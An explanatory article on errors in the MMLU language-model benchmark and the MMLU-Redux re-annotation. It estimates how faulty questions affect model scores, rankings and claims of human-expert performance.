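# "Are We Done with MMLU?": errors in the MMLU benchmark and the MMLU-Redux re-annotation

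## What is MMLU, and why was its answer key doubted?

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark, or standard test, for large language models, the kind of AI system behind ChatGPT. It has 14,042 multiple-choice test questions with four options each, in 57 subjects ranging from elementary mathematics to professional law. For several years it was AI developers' first choice of benchmark when they announced a new model. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) checked a sample of the questions by hand and estimated that 6.49% of the whole test is faulty. The group, led from the University of Edinburgh, released the checked sample as MMLU-Redux.

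### Building and scoring the test

Dan Hendrycks, then at the University of California, Berkeley, built MMLU with six co-authors in 2020 because language models were matching people on tests faster than researchers could write new ones. Models had reached human-level scores on GLUE, a 2018 suite of language tasks, within a year, and on its harder successor about a year after that. Hendrycks and his co-authors wanted material that people have to study to learn (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*).

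They did not write the questions themselves. Graduate and undergraduate students gathered them by hand from free online sources: practice questions for the Graduate Record Examination and the US medical licensing exam, exercises from undergraduate courses, quizzes for readers of Oxford University Press books. The students collected 15,908 in all. The team set aside five per subject as worked examples and 1,540 for tuning, and kept the rest as the test, with at least 100 questions in every subject. (The paper puts the test at 14,079 questions; the released version has 14,042.)

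One example of a sound question is a high-school mathematics item from the set of worked examples. It asks how many numbers are in the list 25, 26, ..., 100, and the options are (A) 75, (B) 76, (C) 22 and (D) 23. The answer key, which lists the options the benchmark records as correct, gives B. That is right, since 100 − 25 + 1 = 76. Option A is there to catch anyone who forgets to add the one.

To put a question to a model, Hendrycks and colleagues wrote a prompt with up to five solved examples from the same subject, then the new question, then the word "Answer:". They compared the probabilities that the model gave to the letters A, B, C and D and took the highest as its choice. The score is plain accuracy:

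accuracy = (questions where the model's choice matches the key) ÷ (all questions)

Random guessing among four options scores 25% on average. On a test of this size, one percentage point is about 140 questions. Scoring is mechanical, so a model that picks the correct answer loses the mark when the answer key is wrong.

### From 43.9% to 90%

GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model in 2020, scored 43.9%. Its three smaller versions scored about 25%, no better than guessing. UnifiedQA, a much smaller model previously trained on other question-answering datasets, had the best score in the original paper, 48.9%. Untrained people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online piecework, scored 34.5%.

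Hendrycks and colleagues also estimated expert performance at 89.8%, a number that press releases later cited often. They did not test experts on MMLU. Where a subject drew on a real exam with published results, they used the score of a test-taker at the 95th percentile (around 87% for the medical licensing exam). Where no such figure existed, they made what they called an educated guess. Model scores, which depend on MMLU's answer key, are therefore compared with a human estimate that comes largely from other exams, marked with the examiners' own keys.

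Progress was quicker than forecasters expected. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) introduced Chinchilla, a model from Google's sister laboratory DeepMind, which scored 67.6%. That was 7.6 points above DeepMind's earlier and much larger Gopher, and higher than the expert forecast of 63.4% for June 2023. Chinchilla passed 90% in four subjects, including sociology and international law. A year later, OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) reported 86.4% for GPT-4, compared with 70.0% for GPT-3.5 and 75.2% for the best rival system.

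In *Gemini* (2023), Google's Gemini Team reported a score of 90.04% for Gemini Ultra and called it the first model to reach human-expert performance on MMLU. The score was 0.24 points, or about 34 questions, above the human-expert level of 89.8%. Google had also changed the testing method by having the model write out its reasoning 32 times for each question. If enough of the attempts agreed, that answer counted. Otherwise, the model used a single immediate answer. With the ordinary five examples and no reasoning, it scored 83.7%, below GPT-4's score.

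Seven months later, Meta published figures for its own flagship model in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), where the ranking of the models also depended on how they were prompted.

| Model | Five examples, no reasoning (%) | Reasoning first (%) | Reported in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7 | 90.04 | *Gemini* |
| GPT-4 | 86.4 | 87.29 | *Gemini* |
| Llama 3 405B | 87.3 | 88.6 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
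| GPT-4o | 89.1 | 88.7 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 89.9 | 88.3 | *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* |

In the reasoning column, Google's scores for both models use the 32-attempt method, while Meta's use one written answer and no worked examples. The last three rows can therefore be compared with each other, but only loosely with the first two. Among the last three, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranks first by one method and last by the other. When the models reason before answering, all three score within 0.4 points of each other.

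MMLU gave companies one number that journalists and investors could compare with a competitor's, and by 2024 the leading scores were so close that small differences came to matter. The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024) quoted Google's chief executive on the 90.0% and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta boasting that a Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU". Maarten Sap, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, told the outlet that "the yardsticks are, like, pretty fundamentally broken". The complaint there was mostly about relevance, since a high score on exam questions is little help in judging when a person can rely on a product.

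MMLU scores also depended on how the test was run. Mai and Liang, in *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM*, re-ran 25 models with standardised prompts on HELM, Stanford University's evaluation software. Many scores were close to the developers' own figures, but some differed by as much as five points. GPT-4 fell from 86.4% to 82.4%, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus from 86.8% to 84.6%, so the gap between them grew from 0.4 points to 2.2. Hugging Face's *What's going on with the Open LLM Leaderboard?* compared three programs for running MMLU and found that the choice of program changed the ranking of models. Developers can reduce these differences by using the same prompts and program, but that does not correct errors in the answer key.

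### How a key goes wrong, and when it starts to matter

The students who assembled MMLU copied questions from web pages and documents in many formats, and copying can introduce errors. Gema and colleagues found questions where the source gives B as the answer but MMLU gives C. In college chemistry, questions that ran over several lines in the original were split incorrectly, so the end of the question became option A and the real option D was lost. They also suspect that whoever reduced five-option questions to four sometimes removed the correct option. Some errors may come from the sources themselves, and some answers become outdated, for example when an accounting standard changes. Gema and colleagues call the original annotation procedure "under-documented", which makes it hard to trace any given error to its cause.

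A model can be marked wrong for reasons other than an error in the answer key. Stanford AI Lab's *Fantastic Bugs* distinguishes wrong keys from ambiguous questions and from grading issues, such as a program that accepts "4" but rejects "$4.00". MMLU avoids most grading issues because its answers are single letters, but Mai and Liang found that Claude 3 tended to reply in full sentences until they told it to give only a letter.

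While models were poor, none of this made much difference. Suppose a share *e* of the questions have a wrong key, and a model that has never seen the key picks the truly correct option on a share *a* of all questions, with its mistakes spread evenly over the other three. Its recorded score is then

*s* = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*/3

where the second term is the credit for mistakes that happen to land on the wrong key. Take *e* = 2%. A model that truly knows 44% of the answers scores 43.5%, and fewer than 2 in 100 of its recorded misses are right answers marked wrong. A model that knows 90% scores 88.3%, and now about 15 in 100 of its misses belong to the key. At 98% true accuracy the share is half. The fault in the test is the same size throughout, but the model's own mistakes shrink around it, until a developer hunting for remaining weaknesses is reading the benchmark's errors as often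 as the model's.

Researchers had already raised similar doubts about ImageNet, the standard test for image classifiers for most of a decade. ImageNet gives each picture one label out of 1,000. In *Are we done with ImageNet?*, whose title Gema and colleagues echo, Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) found three weaknesses in its labels. Many pictures show several prominent objects but have only one label. The original annotators judged one proposed label at a time, so they accepted "quill" for a picture that plainly showed a feather boa. Some classes are also duplicates, such as "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

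To remedy this, the team collected new labels for the 50,000 validation images. Six image models proposed candidate labels. The team kept the old label where all six models agreed with it. For each of the remaining 24,889 images, five human raters judged whether each candidate was present. The new labels allow more than one right answer per image. The team then compared classifiers' progress on the two sets of labels. Among the weaker half of the classifiers, a one-point gain on the old labels went with a gain of about 0.86 points on the new ones, compared with 0.51 points among the stronger half.

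Part of the explanation was that recent classifiers had learned the labellers' habits. Pictures labelled "desktop computer" nearly always show a monitor and a keyboard too, so a classifier that named one of the visible objects at random would match the old label about 30% of the time, but two leading models matched it 71% of the time. This fault is subtler than a wrong answer key, but it bears on MMLU because it shows how a high score can come from predicting the annotators' choices rather than from recognising what is in the picture. Beyer and colleagues answered the question in their title "Yes, and no", because the old labels were near the end of their usefulness but the pictures still made a good test with better labels.

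### The warnings of 2023

Gema and colleagues credit two public warnings from 2023 with drawing attention to errors in MMLU. One was a blog post by Daniel Erenrich, and the other was a video on the YouTube channel AI Explained, whose makers had come across the problem while trying to raise a score.

Philip L and Josh Stapleton (2023), in the video *SmartGPT*, tried to show that the usual way of running MMLU underestimates models because they have to give a letter before doing any reasoning. They wrote their own worked examples for the 21 subjects they thought needed reasoning, let the model reason first, sampled nine answers per question and took the majority. GPT-3.5's score on the full test rose from 70% to 73.7%. They were funding the work themselves and could not afford to run GPT-4 on the full test, so they used a subset of 2,850 questions weighted to match it. GPT-4 scored 88.4%, two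 points above OpenAI's own figure.

The answers now came as paragraphs, so the two had to grade them by hand, which is how they noticed errors in MMLU. GPT-4 had trouble with a business ethics question that said little more than "demand reduction", followed by options such as "1, 3, 4" and "2, 3, 4". Philip L traced the question to its source and found that the original included four numbered statements, which were missing from MMLU. Thirteen of the 100 business ethics questions lacked context of this kind. He spent weeks checking GPT-4's other supposed mistakes against the original sources, and the pair ended up with at least 80 errors across several subjects. They thought the true number was probably in the hundreds, enough to change a final score by up to 2%, at a time when adjacent models on a public leaderboard could be 0.1% apart. They also took their findings to some of MMLU's authors.

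Their evidence that the errors exist is good because they went back to the sources, but it gives only a weak estimate of how common the errors are. Eighty questions are 0.6% of the full test but 2.8% of the subset GPT-4 took. The search also started from questions where GPT-4 and the key disagreed, so it would tend to miss faulty questions where the two matched.

In an online discussion of the video, one commenter replied that almost all datasets have label noise (wrong answers in the key), and that someone publishes a similar exposé of every major one. The commenter put the noise at very roughly 10% for four-option language tests collected through Mechanical Turk, and guessed 1–2% for MMLU. A second participant objected that noise matters more as models' scores get closer to 100%. Another thought the noise could be a real defect but much less important than the word "broken" suggested.

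The guess of 1–2% was not based on a count, but it is consistent with the video's "up to 2%". The two sides mostly disagreed about how much an error rate of that size matters, and both may have had the rate wrong, since neither had checked a random sample. The later figure of 6.49% is several times larger, but it counts unclear questions as well as wrong answer keys, so it does not by itself refute the guess.

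## How was MMLU checked, and how many faulty questions were found?

Fourteen of the sixteen members of Gema's team checked 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects, 5,700 in all, and recorded defects in both the questions and the answer key. Because they chose the questions at random, their results can be generalized to the rest of the test, unlike the errors collected in 2023.

### Four checks in a fixed order

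For each question, the annotators made up to four checks and stopped at the first failure.

The annotators first checked each question's wording. They marked a question as unclear if it was confusingly worded or left out information the reader needs. For example, one econometrics question starts "Consider again the VAR model of equation 16", and a question on human aging asks what a Dr. Shealy advises in "this chapter's Senior View". Neither the equation nor the chapter is included.

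If the question's wording was clear, the annotators checked its four options. Options counted as unclear if they were garbled, too similar or irrelevant to the question. In two astronomy questions, the powers of ten had lost their superscripts, so 10<sup>16</sup> appeared as 1016.

Then they checked whether each question had exactly one correct option. A professional psychology question has none, because 0.12 in the source became 0.42 in MMLU. A formal logic question has two. The answer key marks (F ∧ L) ∧ ¬C as correct and F ∧ L ∧ ¬C as wrong, but both formulas mean that F and L are true and C is false.

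The annotators checked the answer key last, and only for questions that had passed the earlier checks. One virology question asks for the best current option for preventing future outbreaks of Ebola. MMLU's key is D, the rapid dispatch of EU and US army teams to West Africa. The question comes from a quiz for the textbook *Human Virology*, where the answer is A, rebuilding scientific and medical infrastructure and training staff. The right policy is debatable, but the annotators did not have to settle it to find the error, because MMLU's key does not match its source.

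Each question gets a single label because checking stops at the first failure. This probably makes the count of wrong keys a little too low, since an unclear question can also have a wrong key. EvalScope's *MMLU-Redux*, a guide to running the dataset with a third-party testing tool, reproduces a record that looks like an example. The question gives two statements about linear algebra to judge true or false. The first is that a linear map T from a space V to a space W must be injective (it never sends two different vectors to the same place) if dim(V) < dim(W) < 1. No such spaces exist, because a dimension cannot be negative, and the annotator noted that the statement is true only in an empty sense. The annotator marked the question unclear and gave "True, True", the listed key, as the answer. But the 1 is very probably a garbled infinity sign. With that sign restored, the first statement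 is false, because T could send every vector to zero, and the answer becomes "False, True".

### Who did the checking

The annotators looked for a question's original source to confirm a fault when possible. In the global facts subject, they had to consult outside sources for almost every question, and these did not always agree. For example, on a question about perceived corruption in Ethiopia's political parties in 2013, Our World in Data supports MMLU's listed answer, but a Transparency International survey conflicts with it.

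The 14 annotators, whom Gema and colleagues call "human experts", came from universities, the speech-technology company AssemblyAI and the UK Health Security Agency. They are unlikely to have included a specialist in each of the 57 subjects. In the first version of the paper, the group acknowledged that checking MMLU's full range properly would probably require a wider variety of experts. When the fault is a copying error, annotators can make up for much of this missing expertise by finding the question's source. This helps less in professional law, where the annotators noted that legal principles are open to interpretation and often there is no definitive answer.

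### Where the faults came from

Many of the faults come from copying errors. One college biology question has its correct answer pasted into it. In a high-school biology question, the correct option reads only "0". Some college chemistry questions lost their correct answer, option E, when the options were cut from five to four.

Other questions lost instructions, statements or images needed to answer them. One logical fallacies item is just an argument: all spoiled things are inedible, "Timothy is spoiled. So, Timothy is inedible." On the original page, an instruction above the passages told students to pick the fallacy in each one. The fallacy here is using "spoiled" in two senses. Three high-school psychology questions have options such as "I only" and "II only", but the numbered statements are missing. A professional medicine question came with a photograph that MMLU does not include.

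Some questions depend on a place or date they don't mention. The professional law questions are based on US law and the professional accounting questions on US practice, usually without naming the country. The annotators also marked "When was the current Dalai Lama born?" as unclear, because the answer depends on the date. That standard is strict, since most people could look up the answer today and a model that gets it wrong has made a real mistake.

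In a few cases, the error seems to have been in the original source. Most of the errors in formal logic come from Oxford Learning Link, a publisher's website for students, and the annotators found no copying mistakes that would explain them. The "solid slope fallacy" came from a set of online flashcards, and the annotators could not find it anywhere else on Google.

The protocol also has no category for repeated questions, so college physics came out with no faults, even though about 20% of its questions are duplicates.

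### Rates by subject

The rate of faulty questions varies greatly between subjects. The table lists the eleven subjects with the highest rates, and its last column shows each rate multiplied by the number of questions in the subject.

| Subject | Questions in the test | Faulty out of 100 checked | Most common defect | Estimated faulty in the whole subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology | 166 | 57 | Wrong key (33) | 95 |
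| Logical fallacies | 163 | 26 | Unclear question (14) | 42 |
| College chemistry | 100 | 25 | Wrong key (21) | 25 |
| Professional law | 1,534 | 18 | Several correct answers (11) | 276 |
| Human sexuality | 131 | 17 | Mixed | 22 |
| Business ethics | 100 | 14 | Unclear question (14) | 14 |
| Formal logic | 126 | 13 | Several correct answers (9) | 16 |
| Human aging | 223 | 12 | Unclear question (12) | 27 |
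| Global facts | 100 | 12 | Wrong key (6) | 12 |
| Machine learning | 112 | 11 | Unclear options (5) | 12 |
| Miscellaneous | 783 | 10 | Unclear question, no correct answer (4 each) | 78 |

Nine subjects had no faulty questions in their samples, among them prehistory, medical genetics and high-school computer science.

Virology stands out from the other subjects, and many of its wrong answer keys are on easy questions, such as what to call a virus that emerges suddenly and spreads around the world. Gema and colleagues suspect that these errors arose when MMLU's compilers extracted the answers from the textbook's online material. In human sexuality, the problem is more often in the question itself. One item, on Alexander the Great's sexuality, begins "Alexander the Great was probably", and the annotators thought several others were just as speculative.

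### Reworking the 6.49%

To get from the samples to a rate for the whole test, Gema and colleagues used a stratified estimate, in which each subject counts in proportion to its size:

estimated faulty questions = sum over all subjects of (questions in the subject × faulty share of its sample)

The published error rate can be checked from the subject table by multiplying each subject's number of questions by its error rate. Professional law contributes 1,534 × 0.18, or about 276 faulty questions, and virology contributes 166 × 0.57, or about 95. The total for all 57 subjects is about 912 of 14,042 questions, or 6.49%, which matches the published figure. The figures in the rest of this passage are recalculated from the same table rather than quoted from the paper.

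Law accounts for 30% of the estimated faults and virology for only 10%. The rate across the 56 subjects other than law is about 5.1%. In the sample itself, 338 of the 5,700 questions are faulty, or 5.9%. This is lower than 6.49% because law, which has 1,534 questions, counts no more in the sample than a subject with 100.

The samples were random, so the estimate also has a margin of error. If sampling chance is the only source of error, the true rate is probably between about 5.6% and 7.4%. Most of that uncertainty comes from law too, where each faulty question in the sample represents about 15 in the full test. If the annotators had found no fault in five more law questions, the overall estimate would be about half a percentage point lower.

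The same weighting gives a rate for each defect. Across the whole test, 2.47% of questions are unclear, 0.44% have unclear options, 0.62% have no correct answer, 1.54% have more than one, and 1.42% have a wrong key. Only about a fifth of the faulty questions, roughly 200, have a wrong key in the strict sense. The 6.49% total covers all five defects, so citing it as the share of MMLU's recorded answers that are wrong overstates the audit's result more than fourfold. The 1.42% falls within the 1–2% that a commenter guessed in 2023.

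A broader definition of a wrong key could reasonably include questions with no correct option or with two, since a key that names exactly one option can't be right for either. Adding these to the wrong keys gives 3.58%, a little over half of the total. The remaining 2.91% have problems in their wording or options, but the key may still be what the question's writer intended.

### How far the annotators agreed

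A different group of annotators might have drawn these lines elsewhere. To test this, Gema and colleagues compared the labels of three annotators in five subjects with high error rates, using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that allows for luck:

κ = (*p*<sub>o</sub> − *p*<sub>e</sub>) ÷ (1 − *p*<sub>e</sub>)

Here *p*<sub>o</sub> is the share of questions on which two annotators agree, and *p*<sub>e</sub> is the share on which they would be expected to agree if each assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually did. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

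| Subject | Kappa: is the question faulty? | Kappa: which defect, if any? |
|---|---|---|
| Formal logic | 1.0 | 0.96 |
| College chemistry | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Logical fallacies | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Virology | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Human sexuality | 0.64 | 0.64 |

If two annotators each called 57 of the 100 virology questions faulty, they would agree on about 51% of the questions by chance alone (0.57² + 0.43²). A kappa of 0.67 would then mean that they agreed on about 84 questions.

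Gema and colleagues regard this agreement as generally high, and it clearly is for formal logic and college chemistry. In virology and human sexuality, a different annotator would have produced a noticeably different list of faulty questions, though not necessarily a shorter one. Professional law is not among the five subjects, which is a more serious gap. A second opinion would have been most useful there, because professional law contributes more to the 6.49% than any other subject and leaves a lot to interpretation.

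The group's revisions also suggest that some of the labels are debatable. In the first version of the audit, the group labelled 12 of 100 high-school macroeconomics questions as faulty, nine of them because of unclear options. In the second version, it labelled three as faulty.

In an outside check, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) re-examined all 270 high-school mathematics questions for *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*. They found no wrong answer keys and two bad questions, including one that refers to a curve "given parametrically by the equations" but omits the equations. On the 100 questions that MMLU-Redux also covers, the two teams disagreed about only one, because of an annotator's mistake. This is reassuring, but school mathematics is about the easiest subject to agree on because it has definite answers and very few faulty questions.

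### Two versions of MMLU-Redux

The first version of MMLU-Redux, from 2024, had 3,000 questions in 30 subjects. Version 2.0 added the other 27 subjects and brought the total to 5,700 questions. Gema and colleagues described version 2.0 in the paper they presented at a computational linguistics conference in April 2025.

That paper still contains a sentence from the first version saying that "more than 9%" of the examples are incorrect. This was slightly too high even for the first version, whose table has 258 faulty questions out of 3,000, or 8.6%. The 27 new subjects had an error rate of about 3%, which lowered the rate for the whole sample to 5.9%, so the sentence should have been removed when they were added. For MMLU as a whole, 6.49% is the appropriate figure.

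MMLU-Redux does not cover the other 8,342 test questions, and audits in 2026 found errors among them. Because of this gap, *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) could compare its results with MMLU-Redux for only 373 of the 1,000 MMLU questions it examined.

Each record in the dataset has seven fields: the question, its options, MMLU's original key, the type of error (or "ok"), the source, a suggested correct answer and a possible reason for the fault. The suggested answers do not replace the original key, so a program that compares a model's choices with the key field will reproduce MMLU's errors unless users leave out the faulty questions or apply the corrections themselves.

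The answers in MMLU-Redux are corrected only if the testing software makes the corrections, but people often describe it as a repaired test. EvalScope, for example, introduces it as a version of MMLU "with corrected answers". *Unified Audio Intelligence Without Regressing on Text Intelligence* (2026) describes the old 3,000-question version and states that it "eliminates the original annotation errors". *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) gives the size of MMLU-Redux as 5,399 questions, which matches neither the full 5,700 nor the 5,362 that remain after removing the 338 faulty ones. Two scores on "MMLU-Redux" may therefore come from different sets of questions, and readers who want to compare them need to know which version each team used and what it did with the faulty questions.

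## What do the errors do to scores, rankings and claims of progress?

The earlier formula for a model's recorded score allowed only for wrong keys. A more general one covers every kind of faulty question:

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eg*

Here *e* is the share of faulty questions, *a* is the model's accuracy on sound questions, and *g* is the share of faulty questions on which its answer matches the answer key. If *e* is 6.5%, a model that gets 90% of the sound questions right and matches the key on 40% of the faulty ones scores 86.75%.

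Subtracting one model's score from another's gives the gap between them:

gap = (1 − *e*)(*a*<sub>1</sub> − *a*<sub>2</sub>) + *e*(*g*<sub>1</sub> − *g*<sub>2</sub>)

The first part is the real difference in knowledge, slightly reduced, so a true lead of 2 points shows up as 1.87. The second part has little to do with knowledge. If two models are equally accurate on the sound questions, but one matches the answer key on a share of the faulty questions that is 10 percentage points higher, that model leads by 0.65 points, or about 91 questions. A model could gain such a lead by memorising the key, since MMLU's questions and answers are public and can end up in training data.

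### The highest score a perfect model could get

A model that always gives the right answer can still score below 100% on MMLU. It loses points on every question with a wrong answer key (1.42% of the test), and on every question with no correct option (0.62%) unless it happens to choose the answer in the key. The other faulty questions (4.45%) are unclear or have several correct options, so its score on them depends on how it reads the question and which correct option it picks.

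A model that answers every sound question correctly scores about 93.5% if it matches the answer key on none of the flawed ones. If it matches the key on all the flawed questions except those whose keyed answer is wrong, it scores about 98%. If it matches on half of them, with a lucky guess on a quarter of the questions that have no correct option, it scores about 96%. A score well above 98% would be a reason to suspect that the model had learned the key.

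The leading models of 2024 scored 88% to 90%, still several points below this ceiling. A model that scored 90% missed ten points, but it could not have earned between two and six of them by answering correctly.

The errors also distort comparisons between models and human experts, because the experts' 89.8% does not depend on MMLU's answer key. Experts who answered 89.8% of the error-free questions correctly would score only about 84% to 88.5% on the full test. Google compared Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with the 89.8% figure, so the errors put the model at a disadvantage. A fair comparison would have widened its 0.24-point lead, though the expert figure is partly guesswork.

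### Which headline gains survive

The gap formula can also be used to test a claim of progress. Suppose two models were equally good on sound questions. The table shows how far one model would have to lead on the faulty questions to produce the published gap between them.

| Comparison | Published gap (points) | Lead on faulty questions needed (points) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over GPT-3 | 42.5 | Impossible (over 100) |
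| GPT-4 over GPT-3.5 | 16.4 | Impossible (over 100) |
| Chinchilla over Gopher | 7.6 | Impossible (over 100) |
| Gemini Ultra over GPT-4, reasoning first | 2.75 | 42 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet over GPT-4o, five examples | 0.8 | 12 |
| GPT-4o over Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reasoning first | 0.4 | 6 |

MMLU's errors are too few to erase gains of tens of points. Even if GPT-4 had matched the answer key on every faulty question and GPT-3 on none, GPT-4 would still lead by more than 38 points on the questions without errors. Chinchilla's 7.6-point gain would also survive this worst case, but only barely.

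Leads of a point or less near the top of the rankings are too small to trust. A difference in training data or in the reading of vague wording could easily give one model a 6-point lead on the faulty questions, which is about 56 questions. Gemini Ultra's 2.75-point lead is a less clear case. For errors alone to produce it, Gemini Ultra would need a 42-point lead on the faulty questions. That is unlikely, because it would take heavy memorisation by one model and little by the other. But differences in prompts and software, which changed some scores by as much as five points when Mai and Liang re-ran the test, could explain the 2.75-point lead even if the answer key had no errors.

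### Do the errors reorder the models?

Gema and colleagues argue that the errors change rankings. In five subjects with high error rates, they compared each of the ten best HELM models' scores on all questions with its score on only the questions without errors. The counts in the next few paragraphs are calculated from their rounded scores and do not appear in the paper.

The main example in "Are We Done with MMLU?" is Llama 3.1 405B in virology, which ranked 16th among the more than 50 models on HELM when all questions were counted, and first among ten selected models on the sound questions. Within those ten, it rose from eighth to a four-way tie for first, with 40 of the 43 sound questions right. The last-place model got 37 right, so another sample of virology questions could easily have produced a different order.

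The paper's other example is GPT-4 in human sexuality, where accuracy drops from 0.91 on all questions to 0.43 on the sound ones. Removing faulty questions can't cause this drop. An accuracy of 0.91 on the subject's 131 questions means 12 wrong answers, but 0.43 on the 83 sound questions in the sample, all drawn from those 131, means 47.

Two versions of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro have the opposite problem in the same subject. One version's score rises from 0.37 on all 131 questions to 0.94 on the 83 sound ones, which would mean about 48 right answers in the full set but 78 in a subset of it.

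College chemistry is the easiest of the five subjects to check, because it has exactly 100 questions and the annotators looked at all of them. GPT-4 Turbo has 53 right answers on the whole subject but 57 on the 75 sound questions, which is also impossible because those 75 are part of the 100. GPT-4 has the same problem, with 55 and 56.

Mixing two sets of model answers could produce such contradictions. Gema and colleagues date their HELM data to May 2024, but the table includes a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet dated 20 June 2024, so at least some of the data must be newer. In human sexuality, a safety filter may also have blocked replies in one run but not in another. The version published in April 2025 repeats the GPT-4 figures and cites them as a sign that errors in MMLU are "a critical issue", but doesn't explain how the drop could happen.

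Chance also complicates the comparison in professional law, where GPT-4 falls from second on HELM to sixth among the ten models and its accuracy drops from 0.73 to 0.68. The table's caption attributes the first score to HELM, which uses all 1,534 law questions. The second score is based on only 82, which gives a margin of error of about 10 points either way, so the fall may reflect which questions were sampled.

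The five subjects together hold only about 15% of MMLU's questions, and the paper does not rank models on the whole test with and without the faulty questions. Its evidence shows that rankings within a subject with many errors can change when the faulty questions are removed, but not that the overall order of the leading models was wrong. The gap formula shows that this order could have been wrong when the models were less than a point apart.

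The group also found that models do better in subjects with fewer faulty questions. The correlation between accuracy and the share of sound questions is between 0.33 and 0.54, depending on the model, which accounts for roughly 10% to 30% of the variation in accuracy between subjects. Part of the correlation is automatic, because models lose marks on faulty questions. Virology, where only 43% of the sample is sound, is such an outlier that it may account for much of the correlation by itself.

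### Signs of memorised keys

In most of the subjects with the most errors, the models Gema and colleagues compared did worse on faulty questions than on sound ones, as expected. In professional law and formal logic, some did as well or better on the faulty ones. Gema and colleagues suggest this may be evidence of memorisation, reasoning that a model should not be able to match the answer key on a faulty question without having seen it.

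That reasoning works for questions with a wrong key, but only three of the 31 faulty questions in these two subjects have one. Most have several correct answers instead. A model that knows the subject will often match the key on a question with two correct options, because the key is one of them. The samples are also so small that a single formal logic question is worth almost 8 points.

College chemistry is more informative because 21 of its 25 faulty questions have a wrong key. The published scores imply that Llama 3.1 405B matched the key on three of the 25 and Alibaba's Qwen2 72B matched it on 14. At least ten of those 14 must have had a wrong key. If a model as accurate as Qwen2 had never seen the key and its mistakes were spread evenly over the other options, it would match about two of the 21 wrong keys. Qwen2 ranked first of the ten models in the subject on all questions and eighth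 on the sound ones.

This looks more like memorisation than any result in law or formal logic, and it shows how much *g* can differ between models. But it comes from the same column as the impossible scores for GPT-4 and GPT-4 Turbo, so someone would need to check it against the models' answers before drawing a conclusion about Qwen2.

### What a score on MMLU-Redux means

Developers now often report MMLU-Redux scores, and Alibaba reports about 95% for its recent Qwen models. The meaning of that score depends on how the tester treats the 338 faulty questions in MMLU-Redux 2.0.

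Gema and colleagues' usage guidelines leave this to the user.

If the tester drops the faulty questions, a model that scores 95% has missed about 268 of the 5,362 sound ones, or 1 in 20. On all 5,700 questions with the original answer key, a perfect model would score between about 94% and 97.5%, so 95% is close to the limit. If a model with that score matches the key on half of the faulty questions, it has missed only about 2% of the sound ones.

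Using the suggested answers is a compromise, but it corrects only some of the errors. Only 107 of the 338 faulty questions have a wrong key that a tester can replace with another letter. Changing the key can't fix a question with no correct option, and an unclear question needs rewriting.

The difference between these conventions can be several points, more than the gap between most leading models.

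### What happened when others corrected their tests

Correcting errors in other benchmarks has sometimes barely changed the model rankings and sometimes changed them a lot, so fully correcting MMLU could do either.

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. On 12 June 2026 the group released a second version after finding errors in 42% of the problems. It corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338 (Epoch AI, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, 2026). All scores rose, but the ranking of models stayed similar, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 took first place with 87% on the main set.

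An error rate more than six times MMLU's thus barely changed the ranking, probably because of the answer format. A FrontierMath answer is often a specific number or formula, so a model almost never matches a wrong answer key by luck, and *g* is close to zero for every model. The formula then reduces to (1 − *e*)*a*, which lowers all scores in the same proportion and doesn't change the ranking. Models get far more accidental credit on MMLU because each question has only four options.

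The models' order also held in a medical study. *From Small to Large* (Nananukul and Kejriwal, 2026) tested twelve models on 3,076 questions from four medical benchmarks, then had a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, check the answer key on 612 of them. These were the 107 questions that all twelve models missed, the 445 on which the four leading models disagreed, and 60 that every model got right. Claude objected to the key on 136 questions, and a second reviewer, told to defend the published key, rejected 11 of those objections. Removing the other 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and left the order unchanged, except that two DeepSeek models that had tied at 86.83% now differed by 0.3 points.

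This is weaker evidence than it may seem. More than half of the removed questions were ones every model had missed, so removing those was bound to raise all the scores and could not change the ranking. No clinician checked the 125 objections, and only 22 of them were that the answer key was plainly wrong. Most were that the question was ambiguous or that a second answer was equally defensible.

Corrections changed the rankings much more on GSM8K, a test of grade-school math problems. Among the models compared, DeepSeek-R1 rose from third lowest to second place on the corrected version, GSM8K-Platinum. Strong models miss so few of the sound questions on this test that a handful of faulty ones can decide their order, and the top models on MMLU are in a similar position.

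Correcting annotation errors can raise some systems' scores and lower others'. *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards* (2026) examined benchmarks that test whether a system can turn a plain-language question into a database query. It compared rankings on the same questions before and after correction and found only a weak correlation. The system CHESS gained credit on 26 questions and lost it on 4, while SFT CodeS-15B gained credit on 9 and lost it on 13, because many of its earlier successes had come from matching faulty annotations.

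Image classifiers get similar undeserved credit. In *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026), the best of 103 models rose from 62.5% to 70.5% on a set of difficult images when the scorers accepted corrected labels as well as the old ones. Accepting both still rewards a model for matching a wrong label. On images where such matches no longer counted, the model rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%, which could be due to chance. Of the answers first marked wrong, 26% were now marked right, but 13% of those first marked right were now marked wrong.

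These cases suggest that fully correcting MMLU would raise most scores by a few points without changing the order of models whose scores are far apart. The order of models within a point of each other would depend on how often each had given the wrong answers that MMLU marked as correct.

### What a correct key would leave open

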